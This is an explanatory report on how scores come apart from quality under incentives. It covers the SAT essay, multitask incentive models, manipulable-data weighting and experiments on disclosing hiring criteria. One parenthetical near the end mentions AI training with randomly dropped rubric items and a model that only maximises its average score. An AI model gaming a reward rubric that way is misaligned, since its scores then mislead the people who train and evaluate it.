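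According to the Los Angeles Times' *New SAT*, Perelman's alternative was to have students write two substantial essays over a day, with time to plan and revise. Perelman argued that the only effective coaching for such a test would be to teach students how to write. The College Board considered several essays impractical because critics already thought the SAT was too long at nearly four hours.

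In 2012 the College Board's incoming president, David Coleman, invited Perelman to a two-hour meeting, and in March 2014 Coleman announced that the SAT essay would become optional in 2016. Students would now analyse how a writer builds an argument in a supplied passage. Readers could therefore check what a student wrote against the passage, but the question would be essentially the same every time, which made it easier to prepare for. The new essay also had no single holistic score; the College Board's *SAT Essay Scoring* (2017) lists separate scores for reading, analysis and writing.

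By then colleges had other doubts about the essay. Coleman told the Los Angeles Times in 2014 that one essay had not added much to the exam's ability to predict college success. The University of Pennsylvania stopped requiring it in 2015, and THE Journal's *SAT Essay Losing Steam Among Admissions Officers* (2015) quotes the university's admissions director as saying the essay was the least predictive part of the writing section. In *An Update on Reducing and Simplifying Demands on Students*, the College Board announced that it would end the essay after June 2021, except in states that required it for school-day testing. It said students had other ways to show they could write, and that the pandemic had sped up its plans to simplify the exam. Coaching may have weakened the essay's predictions, but a single short essay can predict badly even if nobody games it. According to a 1999 College Board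 report that Winerip cited, tests of this kind have "extremely low reliability", even with two readers.

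## How incentives separate the score from quality

Perelman's students put ready-made quotations into their essays because a better SAT score could help them get into college. They would have had little reason to do this in a practice essay that nobody would grade. Economists have two main models of how the size of a reward affects how useful a score is. The multitask model describes how people divide their effort when a score rewards some parts of a job more than others. The muddled information model describes what an evaluator can learn from scores when some people are better at gaming than others. Most of this work concerns sales figures, tests and credit records, so parts of it don't apply well to subjective ratings.

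### Dividing effort between substance and presentation

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the skills on the test. Economic models of the time usually had only one kind of effort, so they could represent teachers working harder but not teachers working on the wrong things. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) modeled a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer could measure better than others. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that pay based on something other than the employer's real objective generally doesn't produce the best effort, even from workers who don't mind risk.

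Suppose the health service pays a writer for each point its raters award to an answer. The writer can put effort into substance, which means getting the advice right, or into presentation, which means headings, references and a confident tone. Only substance has value to the service. But the raters notice presentation more easily, so a unit of effort on substance adds 0.6 to the score and a unit on presentation adds 0.8.

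The writer adds effort of each kind until a little more would cost more than it earned. Presentation earns more per unit, so the writer does more of it. Let a₁ be effort on substance, a₂ effort on presentation and b the payment per point. The score is 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂, the value to the service is a₁, and the cost to the writer is ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The writer's best choice is a₁ = 0.6b and a₂ = 0.8b, which gives a score of 0.36b + 0.64b = b and a value of 0.6b.

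| Payment per point | Substance (= value) | Presentation | Score | Cost of effort | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0 |

With a payment of 1, the score rises by 1.0 but the value by only 0.6. The cost of effort matters to the service as well as the writer, because nobody will take a job whose pay doesn't cover it. For a payment of b, value minus cost is 0.6b − b²/2, which is highest at b = 0.6. At b = 1.2 it is zero, so the two parties together gain nothing from the incentive. If the score measured substance alone, the best payment would be 1, and value minus cost would be 0.5. The best payment is therefore smaller when the measure is distorted, and it yields only 0.18 instead of 0.5.

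Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives the general formula. If the two efforts add f₁ and f₂ to value and g₁ and g₂ to the score, the best payment per point is

b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (|f| / |g|) cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the arrows (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂). The ratio |f|/|g| adjusts for scale. If raters switched from a ten-point to a twenty-point scale, each point should earn half as much. The cosine measures alignment. It is 1 when the score rewards the efforts in the same proportions as the service values them, and 0 when the score rewards only efforts that have no value. In the example the angle is about 53 degrees and the cosine is 0.6.

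Alignment is different from correlation, which is what people usually check. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Gibbons uses this work to argue that a measure can correlate highly with what the employer wants and still be a bad basis for pay. A company's accounting earnings and share price both fall in a recession, but a manager paid on earnings can still neglect the long-term projects that the share price reflects. Likewise, hard medical questions might lower both the scores of answers and their accuracy. The service would then find a reassuring correlation, but could not infer from it what a writer would do to earn more points.

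Lowering the payment helps only to a limited extent in this example, because the writer spends four units of effort on presentation for every three on substance whatever the payment. Cutting it from 1 to 0.6 reduces the wasted effort but also makes the advice worse. Improving the measure helps more. If the service could get raters to weight substance 0.8 and presentation 0.6, the best payment would rise to 0.8, and value minus cost would rise from 0.18 to 0.32.

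### When the two efforts compete for the same hours

The example assumes that working on presentation doesn't make work on substance harder. Gibbons points out that this leaves out a potentially important case, in which the tasks compete for the worker's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom focus on that case. They assume that the burden on the worker depends only on total hours, and that people will willingly work up to some number of hours without a bonus.

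Suppose the writer is happy to work eight hours a day for a fixed salary and will spend them all on substance if the service asks. Now suppose the service adds a bonus for each point of the score, however small. An hour of presentation raises the score by 0.8 points and an hour of substance raises it by 0.6, so the writer moves all eight hours to presentation, and the advice becomes worthless. When effort on presentation didn't take time from substance, the bonus was too strong but still led to some extra substance. Here it removes the substance the writer would have supplied without it, so the best bonus is zero.

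Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a result like this for a builder remodelling a home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worth nothing if the builder ignores these. The best contract then pays a fixed amount, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. They think this helps explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for punctuality although commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check their quality. (Another explanation, which they mention, is that homeowners keep changing the design.)

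Most pairs of tasks fall somewhere between separate and fully interchangeable. Leaving out measurement error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus on the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

For a teacher, B₁ is the value of a little more effort on tested skills and B₂ the value of a little more on untested ones. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's cost of effort, is how much effort the teacher takes away from untested skills for each unit added to tested ones. If both kinds of skill are worth 1 and the teacher takes away half a unit, the bonus should be 0.5. If untested skills are worth 2, it should be zero. If they are worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, so in theory the school should penalise good test results. But if teaching children to read makes it easier to teach them to reason, the ratio is negative and the bonus should be higher than 1. The teachers'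 dispute therefore depends partly on whether work on tested skills crowds out the rest or supports it, which the theory can't settle.

The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite is indirect. Electronics firms were more likely to use their own sales staff, instead of independent representatives on commission, where they found it hard to measure each person's sales. Managers of fast-food restaurants owned by the chain typically had no explicit bonus for profit or sales, while franchisees in almost identical restaurants kept at least 90% of their sales revenue. This contrast fits the model, because a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business and so has a reason not to run it down, but it doesn't rule out other explanations for how companies organise themselves. In a review of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) predicts that employers will rarely use an explicit formula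 to pay people in complex jobs.

Strong incentives can work well in simpler jobs. Gibbons cites a study of a company that installs car windscreens, where output rose after the company replaced salaries with payment per windscreen. Existing workers had more reason to work hard, and the company attracted people who were good at the job. Most jobs are harder to define and monitor than installing windscreens.

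An employer can also change who does the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it should give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. The health service might pay a doctor a salary to write the advice and pay an editor by the score to present it. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) considers whom to hire when one person has to do both. It finds that if a company wants both profits and social impact but can measure profits better, it may do best to appoint a manager who cares too much about impact. The company can then pay strongly for profits without the manager neglecting impact. So an employer can sometimes attach a large bonus to a distorted measure, provided it can find people who value what the measure leaves out.

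Subjective ratings differ from the multitask model in ways that can help or hurt. The model's weights of 0.6 and 0.8 are fixed and the writer knows them, but a human rater may notice that the references are padding and stop rewarding them. Some employers therefore combine ratings with a formula. At Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer known for paying workers by the piece, about half of a worker's pay was a bonus that depended on how the supervisor judged qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

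But a court can't enforce a promise to pay for good work when only the employer judges whether the work was good, and the employer can save money by calling good work mediocre. In the model in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993), an employer stays honest mainly because the continuing relationship is valuable. Better objective measures can make that relationship more valuable, and in some circumstances the employer should then put more weight on subjective ratings, because workers have more reason to trust them. An employer who relies on ratings therefore can't just set b at 0.6, because the strength of the incentive depends on how much workers believe the employer will pay.

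### How high stakes muddle information

The multitask example had only one writer. When there are several, some are much better than others at impressing raters, so the bonus raises some scores more than others. If all the scores rose by the same amount, the service could still see who was best. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study what happens when people differ in two ways but the evaluator sees only one number.

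The first is the natural level, which is what someone would score if nothing depended on it. The second is gaming ability, or how cheaply a person can raise the score above that level. It can include skill, money for coaching and willingness to cheat. The stakes are what an extra point is worth to the person being scored. In a simple version of the model,

score = natural level + stakes × gaming ability.

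Suppose one writer has a natural level of 2 and no gaming ability, while another has a natural level of 0 and a gaming ability of 2. When nothing depends on the score, they score 2 and 0, which ranks them correctly. At stakes of 1, they both score 2. At stakes of 2, the weaker writer scores 4 and the stronger writer still scores 2.

In a large group where natural level and gaming ability are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, the variance of the scores is 1 + stakes². Natural level contributes 1 of that, so it explains 100%, 50% and 20% of the variation in scores at stakes of 0, 1 and 2. At stakes of 2, gaming ability explains the other 80%, which makes the score a fairly good measure of who games well.

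Gaming makes scores less informative because people differ in how well they can do it. If everyone were equally good at gaming, the evaluator could subtract the same amount from every score and lose no information. Scores also stay informative in some older models of signalling, where better people can raise their scores more easily. The best people then raise theirs the most, so the order stays right even though everyone wastes effort. Muddling requires that some people with low natural levels can raise their scores more easily than some people with high ones, which seems likely wherever coaching is expensive or cheating is possible.

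The 2019 paper also shows that a score can become less informative to its existing users when others start using it. If landlords start checking credit scores that only lenders used before, borrowers have more to gain from a high score and will do more to raise it, so lenders may learn less from the same number.

The simple model leaves out the noise that raters add to subjective ratings. A single rater's reliability of 0.25, as in the spinal surgery study, is equivalent to noise with a variance of 3 in the example. Natural level then explains only 25%, 20% and 12.5% of the variation at stakes of 0, 1 and 2. Averaging over more raters raises these figures towards 100%, 50% and 20% but no higher, because averaging can't remove errors the raters share, including those caused by gaming that fools them all.

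The model also assumes that the evaluator wants to know the natural level. For ratings, that may be false even when nobody is gaming them. The participants who couldn't tell inaccurate medical answers from doctors' answers were rating text that nobody had written to win their approval. Removing the stakes would make such ratings harder to game, but it wouldn't make them accurate.

### Trusting the score less than the data suggest

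Evaluators can respond to gaming by giving the score less weight, but how much less is not obvious, because the weight itself affects how much people game. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out the answer. Let the evaluator's estimate of someone's natural level be β times the score, measured as a difference from the average, and suppose people want the estimate to be high. An extra point of score is then worth β to them, so the stakes equal the weight and the score is

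x = η + βγ,

where η is natural level and γ is gaming ability, again with variances of 1 and no correlation.

If the evaluator starts with data from a time when nobody gamed the score, the best-fitting weight is 1. Once the evaluator uses that weight, people game the score, and the best-fitting weight in the new data is only 0.5. Switching to 0.5 reduces gaming, and the best-fitting weight rises to 0.8. In general, when the evaluator uses a weight of β, the best-fitting weight in the resulting data is 1/(1 + β²). If the evaluator keeps updating, the weight settles where β = 1/(1 + β²), which is about 0.68. Most statisticians would be content with that weight because it fits the data it produces.

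It isn't the most accurate weight. The estimate is βη + β²γ, so it misses the natural level by β²γ − (1 − β)η, and the mean squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences between people. The second is the error from gaming, which rises quickly because a larger weight both encourages gaming and passes more of it on to the estimate. The sum is smallest at a weight of about 0.59.

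| Policy | Weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1 |
| Best committed weight | 0.59 | 0.289 |
| Weight that looks right afterwards | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| Trust the score as if nobody gamed it | 1 | 1 |

The evaluator should set the weight below 0.68. If the weight drops by 0.01, people game a little less, and the error that would remain even with the best use of the scores falls by about 0.0064. The evaluator is no longer making the best use of the scores, but this adds only about 0.0004 of error, because small departures from an optimum have very little effect. Each further cut removes less error and adds more, until the two amounts are equal at 0.59.

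The organisation will find it hard to keep the weight at 0.59. Using that weight makes the scores more informative, so the weight that best fits the data rises to 0.74. Any analyst who checks will report that the organisation is throwing away information, which is true of the scores already collected. But if the people being scored expect the organisation to raise the weight, they will game the scores as if it already had, and the weight will drift back to 0.68.

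Competition makes it harder for a college to discourage gaming by giving test scores less weight. A college that promised to use scores less than its rivals would choose worse students and have almost no effect on how much applicants studied for the test. Frankel and Kartik suggest that the more competitive the college sector is, the less accurate its admissions will be. A dominant search engine has more influence over gaming because websites adapt their pages specifically to its rankings.

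In this example, the error falls by only about 9%. When gaming ability is unrelated to natural level, the best committed weight is always at least about 79% of the weight that looks right afterwards. The error can fall much more if the people who game most also tend to be the worst. That may be true of online sellers, since one who buys fake reviews may also cut corners on the product.

The conclusion can reverse if the evaluator values gaming ability. A student who is good at preparing for a test may also be good at preparing for university courses. In the example, once gaming ability accounts for more than about 38% of the weight in what the evaluator wants to predict, the evaluator should trust the score more than the data suggest. The evaluator may also want a larger weight if preparation teaches people something useful. Frankel and Kartik treat preparation as pure gaming, and count neither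 the useful effort it might produce nor the time people waste on it. The wasted time would be a reason for an even smaller weight.

Frankel and Kartik consider only rules that multiply the score by a fixed weight. Subjective ratings often can't follow such a rule even approximately, because most scales have a top mark. If half the answers get five out of five, the scores don't distinguish them, even if all the writers are equally good at gaming. Frankel and Kartik show in a simple model with a ceiling that a similar argument for a smaller weight still applies.

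A rater also can't easily commit to being 14% less impressed by a polished answer, which is roughly what moving from 0.68 to 0.59 would require. The organisation that uses the ratings can more easily commit to giving them less weight. For example, an employer could announce that ratings will determine no more than a certain share of the annual bonus, and keep to that limit even in years when the ratings look unusually trustworthy.

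### Combining several criteria

Most scores combine several features, some of which are easier to game than others. A lender, for instance, may see only a credit score, which a scoring company calculates from features such as the length of a borrower's credit history and the share of available credit in use. Borrowers can lower that share by spreading their spending over several cards, which doesn't make them more likely to repay. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) examines how the company should weight the features to make the lender's decisions as accurate as possible.

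If the lender could see every feature, it would give each one the weight that looked right afterwards, and borrowers would game accordingly. The scoring company can avoid this by publishing only the total. It can then commit to a low weight on features where people differ a lot in gaming ability, because the lender can't recover the individual features from the total and reweight them. But the company can't just lower all the weights. If a one-point difference in score came to mean more than a one-point difference in quality, the lender would react more strongly to the score. The company therefore has to give other features more weight than looks right, so that the total stays correct on average.

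In one of Ball's examples, two features predict quality equally well when nobody games them, but borrowers' ability to game the second is twice as spread out. If the lender sees both features, Ball's equations give weights of about 0.338 and 0.285. If the lender sees only a published score, the best score uses weights of 0.350 and 0.273. Given how borrowers respond to that score, a lender who could see the features would prefer 0.335 and 0.289, so the score overweights the first feature and underweights the second.

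The improvement here is tiny. The mean squared error falls from 0.3770 to 0.3764, and would fall only to 0.3747 if the lender could commit to its own weights. There is no improvement if the score uses only one feature, because a lender who knows the formula can work out the feature from the score.

A feature is more likely to deserve underweighting if people vary a lot in their ability to game it, or if it would be a precise guide to quality without gaming. Precision matters because precise features get large weights, which give people more reason to game them. Ball measures underweighting against the weight that looks right afterwards, so the more precise of two otherwise similar features still gets more weight in absolute terms.

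These results assume one scoring company, fixed weights and no link between people's gaming ability and their quality. Ball also finds that adding random noise to the score doesn't help, because the borrowers in the model care only about the average decision. But Ederer and colleagues show that random criteria can discourage gaming by people who dislike risk.

For a rubric, Ball's result would favour publishing only the total and shifting weight towards items that writers differ little in their ability to game, such as whether the answer correctly names the breathing problems that need a doctor. Publishing a score for each criterion would lose this advantage, though it would help writers see what to improve. The approach also needs raters to score each criterion separately, which many of the lecturers studied by Bloxham and colleagues did not do. If raters give a polished answer high marks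 for everything, moving weight from presentation to accuracy will hardly change its total.

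## What changes when the scored party knows the criteria

In Ball's model the lender sees only the total, but borrowers know exactly how the company calculates it. An organisation could go further and hide the criteria from the people it scores. The case for doing so assumes that people aim at criteria they know about, and that aiming raises their scores without improving their work. If both assumptions are true, disclosure should make scores less informative, at least when some people are better at aiming than others.

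Psychologists who study hiring have tested these premises by telling some candidates what the assessors are looking for and leaving others to guess. Their experiments use structured interviews, in which interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and follow a scoring guide, and assessment centres, which are sets of simulated work tasks.

### Telling interviewees what each question measures

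*Transparency in Structured Interviews* (Klehe, König and colleagues, 2008) reports two experiments with 123 and 269 people who had signed up for job-application training. The participants imagined they were applying to become management trainees. In the first experiment, one group received a handout defining the four qualities interviewers would score, such as leadership and systematic planning. In the second, which covered three qualities, the informed group also heard before each question which quality it concerned.

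The first premise held up fairly well, since informed candidates mostly said they had tried to present themselves in line with the criteria. Candidates who weren't told the criteria also tried to guess and meet them, though they often guessed wrong. When Klehe and colleagues gave these candidates a list of eight qualities and asked which one each question had measured, they were right for 54% of the planning questions, 42% of the leadership questions and 37% of the cooperation questions, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

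Disclosure raised scores for every quality in both experiments. In the second, the average rose from about 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. This increase doesn't by itself establish the second premise, because a higher score isn't necessarily an inflated one. One question in the first experiment asked how candidates had coped with revising two years of material for their university exams. The scoring guide gave top marks for making a schedule, setting priorities and organising a study group. A candidate who thought the question was about cooperation might describe helping classmates and never mention having made a schedule. Telling this candidate that the question is about planning would correct a score that was too low. It would also prompt a candidate who never had a schedule to invent one, and the interviewer couldn't tell the invented schedule from a real one.

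Klehe and colleagues looked for signs of the second kind of response. Informed candidates who scored highly on questionnaires about wanting to look good did not do significantly better in the interview. This is only weak evidence against it, since someone can invent a revision schedule without habitually exaggerating.

They also found that telling candidates the criteria improved construct validity, meaning how well the scores for leadership, planning and cooperation measure three separate qualities. In the second experiment, a statistical model with three qualities described the informed candidates' scores better than a model with one general quality, but this was not true for the uninformed candidates. The first experiment's results were less clear. After disclosure, scores for the same quality agreed more across different types of question, but scores for different qualities also became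 more alike. An employer deciding which trainee needs help with planning would still have reason to prefer an interview in which candidates know the criteria.

An employer deciding whom to hire cares more about criterion validity, which here means how well interview scores predict job performance. To test it, Klehe and colleagues had the 269 candidates complete two group discussions and an event-scheduling exercise, then correlated their performance with their interview scores. The average correlation was 0.24 for uninformed candidates and 0.22 for informed ones. This difference doesn't suggest that disclosure reduced validity, but it doesn't rule that out either, because with groups this size the difference would have to be about 0.2 to be statistically significant. The exercises were also only a substitute for job performance.

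### When candidates have to act

Interviewees only have to say what they would do. One leadership question asked how they would handle a new department whose staff didn't trust them, and the scoring guide gave top marks for seeking regular contact with the staff and encouraging them to talk about their work. Anyone who knows the question is about leadership can give that answer. It is harder to do it well in front of assessors, with a trained actor playing a reluctant subordinate.

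This may explain why disclosure changed scores so little in the two experiments in *The Transparent Assessment Centre* (Kolk, Born and van der Flier, 2003). The first randomly assigned 149 students to either a 15-minute explanation of the criteria or a session on irrelevant topics. Only sensitivity scores changed, partly because they fell in the uninformed group. Even after the explanation, 39 of the 99 informed students did not report aiming at the criteria. In the second experiment, among 690 people applying for real jobs, average scores didn't change. As in the interviews, the applicants' scores separated the qualities better after disclosure.

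Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues (2011), in *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work*, mention other assessment centres where disclosing the criteria raised scores. They suggest that studies finding no rise may have disclosed too little or had too few participants. Sample size does not convincingly explain the result with 690 applicants.

In *Transparency of Assessment Centers*, Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues compared assessment scores with performance at work, which neither of Kolk and colleagues' experiments did. The 194 participants already had jobs, and their supervisors rated their work. Participants spent a day on two presentations and two group discussions. Whether they learned the criteria depended on which weekend they attended, so assignment wasn't random, though the two groups were similar in age, intelligence and experience. Disclosure made no difference to average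 scores, but the overall score correlated 0.24 with supervisors' ratings of task performance when the criteria were hidden and only 0.08 when they were disclosed.

The evidence for a real difference is weaker than these figures suggest. The significance test (p = 0.045) treated five pairs of correlations, one pair for each quality, as independent observations, although the same people supplied all five pairs. Comparing the two overall correlations directly, with about 88 people in each group, gives a p-value of about 0.28. The participants also worked in many different jobs, and the tasks weren't designed to predict performance in any particular one.

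A second result from the same study is statistically stronger. Participants reported how much they had promoted themselves during the day, and the average was almost the same in both groups. People who promoted themselves more tended to have better ratings from their supervisors in the group that wasn't told the criteria (a correlation of 0.24), but worse ones in the group that was (−0.20). The difference between the correlations was significant (p = 0.003). Perhaps weaker employees used the list of criteria to describe strengths they didn't have. If so, disclosure made the scores less informative by helping those employees.

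Kleinmann and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that found larger differences. One tested whether scores in an assessment centre predicted performance in a second assessment centre. The other tested whether directiveness scores in a flight simulator predicted how directive participants said they were in the cockpit a year later.

| Experiment | What the score had to predict | Correlation, criteria hidden | Correlation, criteria disclosed |
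|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinmann, 1997 | A second assessment centre | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Smith-Jentsch and others, 2001 | Self-reported behaviour a year later | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| Klehe and colleagues | Simulated work tasks | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Ingold and colleagues | Supervisors' ratings | 0.24 | 0.08 |

All four differences favour secrecy, so disclosure probably reduces criterion validity somewhat, though the size of the loss is very uncertain. The comparison in the first row was also biased towards secrecy, because the second assessment centre hid its criteria too, and anyone good at guessing hidden criteria would tend to do well in both.

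### What guessing the criteria measures

Psychologists use the term "ability to identify criteria" for how well candidates can work out what assessors are scoring. To measure it, they ask candidates after each task to write down what they think the assessors were scoring, with examples of relevant behaviour. Raters then score each guess from 0 (no fit with the real criterion) to 3 (complete fit). Candidates know that their guesses won't affect the result.

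People who are better at guessing the criteria tend to perform better in selection procedures, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.49 in the studies that Kleinmann and colleagues review. Guessing ability is only modestly related to general cognitive ability, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.30. In *I know what you want to know*, Melchers, Klehe and colleagues (2009) found that it predicted the scores of 92 interviewees even after controlling for cognitive ability.

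How well people guess the criteria also predicts how supervisors rate their work. In one assessment centre that Kleinmann and colleagues describe, the official score correlated with supervisors' ratings at 0.21, and guessing correlated with them at 0.27. Once the researchers held guessing constant, the official score no longer significantly predicted the ratings. *Why do Situational Interviews Predict Job Performance?* (Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues, 2014) studied 97 people who answered questions about hypothetical situations at work. It found that guessing predicted their supervisors' ratings and accounted for part of the link between those ratings and interview scores.

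One explanation is that jobs have hidden criteria too. A new manager may not be told that a meeting is meant to reassure a nervous client, and one who works it out will do better. An assessment with hidden criteria would then also test the useful skill of working out what is wanted, and disclosing the criteria would remove that test. This would explain why scores given under disclosed criteria could separate leadership from planning more cleanly but predict job performance less well.

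But a supervisor's rating is also subjective. Someone who can tell what assessors want to see can probably tell what a boss wants to see, and may get a better rating without doing better work. In the earlier model's terms, the interview score and the supervisor's rating might share some of the error b as well as some of the quality q. The studies can't separate these explanations because all their measures of the work depend on someone's opinion. Sales figures or error rates would help in jobs that have them.

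A third possibility is that some candidates already know the criteria. The participants in these studies were applying to an organisation that didn't exist, so none of them could ask a friend who worked there. Klehe and colleagues warn that when a well-known employer reuses an interview, some applicants will have learned the questions and the scoring from earlier applicants or from agencies that sell such information. In their second experiment, knowing the criteria raised scores by 0.54 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the quality being rated, so an average candidate who had seen the list would outscore about 70% to 75% of those who hadn't. The employer might attribute that difference to perceptiveness when it was partly due to candidates' contacts.

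### The theory of unpredictable criteria

The experiments compare candidates who know what the assessors want with candidates who don't. Assessors can also let people know everything that might count but not what will count this time. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed this for civil service examinations in 1830. In a passage quoted by Ederer and colleagues, he argued that if candidates can't predict which part of the field the examiners will test, aptitude becomes "of equal necessity in relation to every part". The vocabulary teacher who knew which 25 of the 500 words would be on the test drilled only those, but a teacher who knew only the full list would have to teach all 500.

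The government scored English hospitals on published, precisely defined indicators. In 2004 Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood called for "more randomness in the assessment of performance, at the expense of transparency". They compared this to an exam with unseen questions, for which it is safest to cover the syllabus. The magazine U.S. News also published the exact weights behind its law school rankings. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise their median admission scores, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would become less open about its method.

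Ederer and colleagues built a model to find out when the benefits of unpredictability outweigh its drawbacks. Suppose the health service wants its answers to cover both the warning signs of serious illness and how to care for the child at home. Each writer finds one topic easier, but the service doesn't know which. Earning a point takes an hour on the easier topic and an hour and a quarter on the harder one. In a nine-hour day, a writer can earn nine points on the easier topic or four on each.

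If the service pays $5 for every point, the writer earns $45 by specialising and $40 by covering both topics, so the writer specialises. The service could make up for the extra time the harder topic takes by paying $6.25 a point for it. But the service doesn't know which topic each writer finds harder, so it would have to offer both versions of the contract, and each writer would choose the one that paid extra for the topic they already found easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published contracts with a fixed rate for each topic can get both kinds of writer to work on both topics.

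Now suppose the service announces that it will toss a coin after the work is done and pay $10 per point for one topic and nothing for the other. The average rate is still $5. A writer who specialises gets $90 or nothing, while one who earns four points on each topic gets $40 whichever way the coin lands. A writer who dislikes risk will give up some average pay to make the two outcomes more alike. In the model, the writer shifts effort to the harder topic until the gap between the two scores is

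gap = ln(1.25) / (10r),

where 1.25 is the relative cost of the harder topic, 10 is the payment per point and r measures how much the writer dislikes risk. A more concrete measure of r is the certain payment that the writer would accept instead of a fifty-fifty chance of $90 or nothing.

| Certain payment the writer would accept | Points on easier topic | Points on harder topic | Pay, depending on the coin |
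|---|---|---|---|
| $42.50 or more | 9 | 0 | $90 or $0 |
| $35 | 5.2 | 3.0 | $52 or $30 |
| $27 | 4.6 | 3.5 | $46 or $35 |

The service has to compensate the writer for two kinds of risk. The first is the coin toss, which costs the $35 writer about $0.60. The second is random noise in the raters' scores. If the scores for each topic have a standard deviation of two points, compensating the writer for this noise costs $1 when the service pays for both topics, because errors on one partly cancel errors on the other, and $2 when only one topic counts. The service can reduce this second cost by also paying a little for the losing topic. But the writer then has less reason to cover both, and splitting the same total effort less evenly makes the coin toss more expensive to compensate.

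Ederer and colleagues show that a suitable published contract is better than the coin toss if any of three conditions holds. First, the service knows which topic each writer finds harder, so it can pay more for that one. Second, the writer isn't risk-averse enough for the coin toss to make them work on both topics. The writer in the top row of the table, for example, specialises anyway and has to be compensated for pointless risk. Third, the service doesn't value balance enough. For the coin toss to be better in this example, an extra point on the neglected topic would have to be worth more than 1.25 times as much as one on the other topic.

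Choosing the formula at random works best when the writer only slightly prefers one topic, strongly dislikes risk, and works for someone who badly needs both. It also helps if the raters' errors are small or affect both topics alike, since scoring both would then do little to cancel them. In some extreme cases the employer does almost as well as if it knew every writer's preferences. This can work even if writers don't trust the employer to choose at random. If the employer can choose the formula after seeing the scores, it will save money by paying for the weaker topic, and writers who expect this have even more reason to avoid being weak in either.

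Ederer and colleagues compare the random contract only with published contracts that pay a fixed rate for each topic. They acknowledge that a more complicated published contract could in principle replace the random one and cost less. They object that such contracts are hard to describe and understand. That may be true in general, but the service could announce that it will pay for the lower of the two scores, which most writers would understand.

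Randomness also solves only one of the problems in this report. In the model both topics are valuable, and the danger is that the writer neglects one. Tossing a coin between accuracy and the number of references would sometimes reward the references alone, which no parent needs. And people have to dislike risk for the method to work. (AI developers who randomly drop rubric items during training use a similar idea, but a model trained only to raise its average score has no such dislike.)

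### The case for disclosure

The fairness argument for disclosing criteria is that some candidates usually know them already. Kolk and colleagues say candidates learn what assessors want from books, conversations, training and earlier assessment centres. Candidates with money or contacts have more of these sources, and an employer can remove that advantage with little effort by telling everyone the criteria. Kolk and colleagues also quote the psychologist Paul Sackett, who in 1987 asked people who run assessment centres whether they would object if he coached their candidates for 30 minutes beforehand. Sackett argued that any differences between candidates that half an hour can remove were never real differences in ability.

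The research on guessing is the best answer to Sackett, because a short briefing could remove the effect of a skill that candidates will need at work. But an employer who wants this skill could test for it openly by telling everyone the interview criteria, then giving them an unfamiliar situation and asking what matters in it. Kleinmann and colleagues say researchers don't yet know whether such a test would work when a job depended on it.

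Candidates may not notice the unfairness. In the experiment with supervisors' ratings, Ingold and colleagues asked participants whether they had been able to show what they could do, and the informed and uninformed groups gave almost identical answers. These answers are weak evidence about whether secrecy is fair, because the uninformed participants didn't know that others had a list of the criteria.

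The learning argument is that secrecy prevents people from working on what the assessors value, as well as from gaming the criteria. If the service wants every answer to name the breathing problems that mean a baby needs a doctor, a writer who knows this can learn them, while one who doesn't may spend the time on something else. Secrecy also makes feedback difficult, because telling a rejected candidate what went wrong reveals what the assessors wanted. Klehe and colleagues note that such feedback can spoil an interview for later applicants, whereas an employer that discloses its criteria can explain its decisions and keep using the same questions.

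None of the experiments properly tested this argument. The informed candidates learned the criteria on the day, often minutes before they needed them, so they had time to change what they said about themselves but not to become better at planning. A school that publishes its essay criteria in September gives students months to improve, so its results could be much better than the hiring experiments suggest. They could also be worse, because students could use those months to learn how to fake meeting the criteria.

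Accountability matters most when the scorer has power over the people it scores. People can't object to a criterion they have never seen. If a law firm had to publish "can talk about golf" as a criterion, applicants could object and the firm might be embarrassed into dropping it. Secrecy also lets a rater change the criteria after seeing the work, to favour a friend or avoid paying a bonus, and the person who loses out can't prove it. The organisation suffers too, because the people it scores are often the first to notice that a criterion is wrong. A nurse could point out that a hospital's checklist penalises her for spending longer with dying patients, but only if she has seen the checklist.

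Publishing the criteria doesn't guarantee any of this. In a think-aloud study by Bloxham and colleagues, many of the lecturers had written criteria but didn't use them, so their students could have studied the rubric carefully and still not known what the marker cared about.

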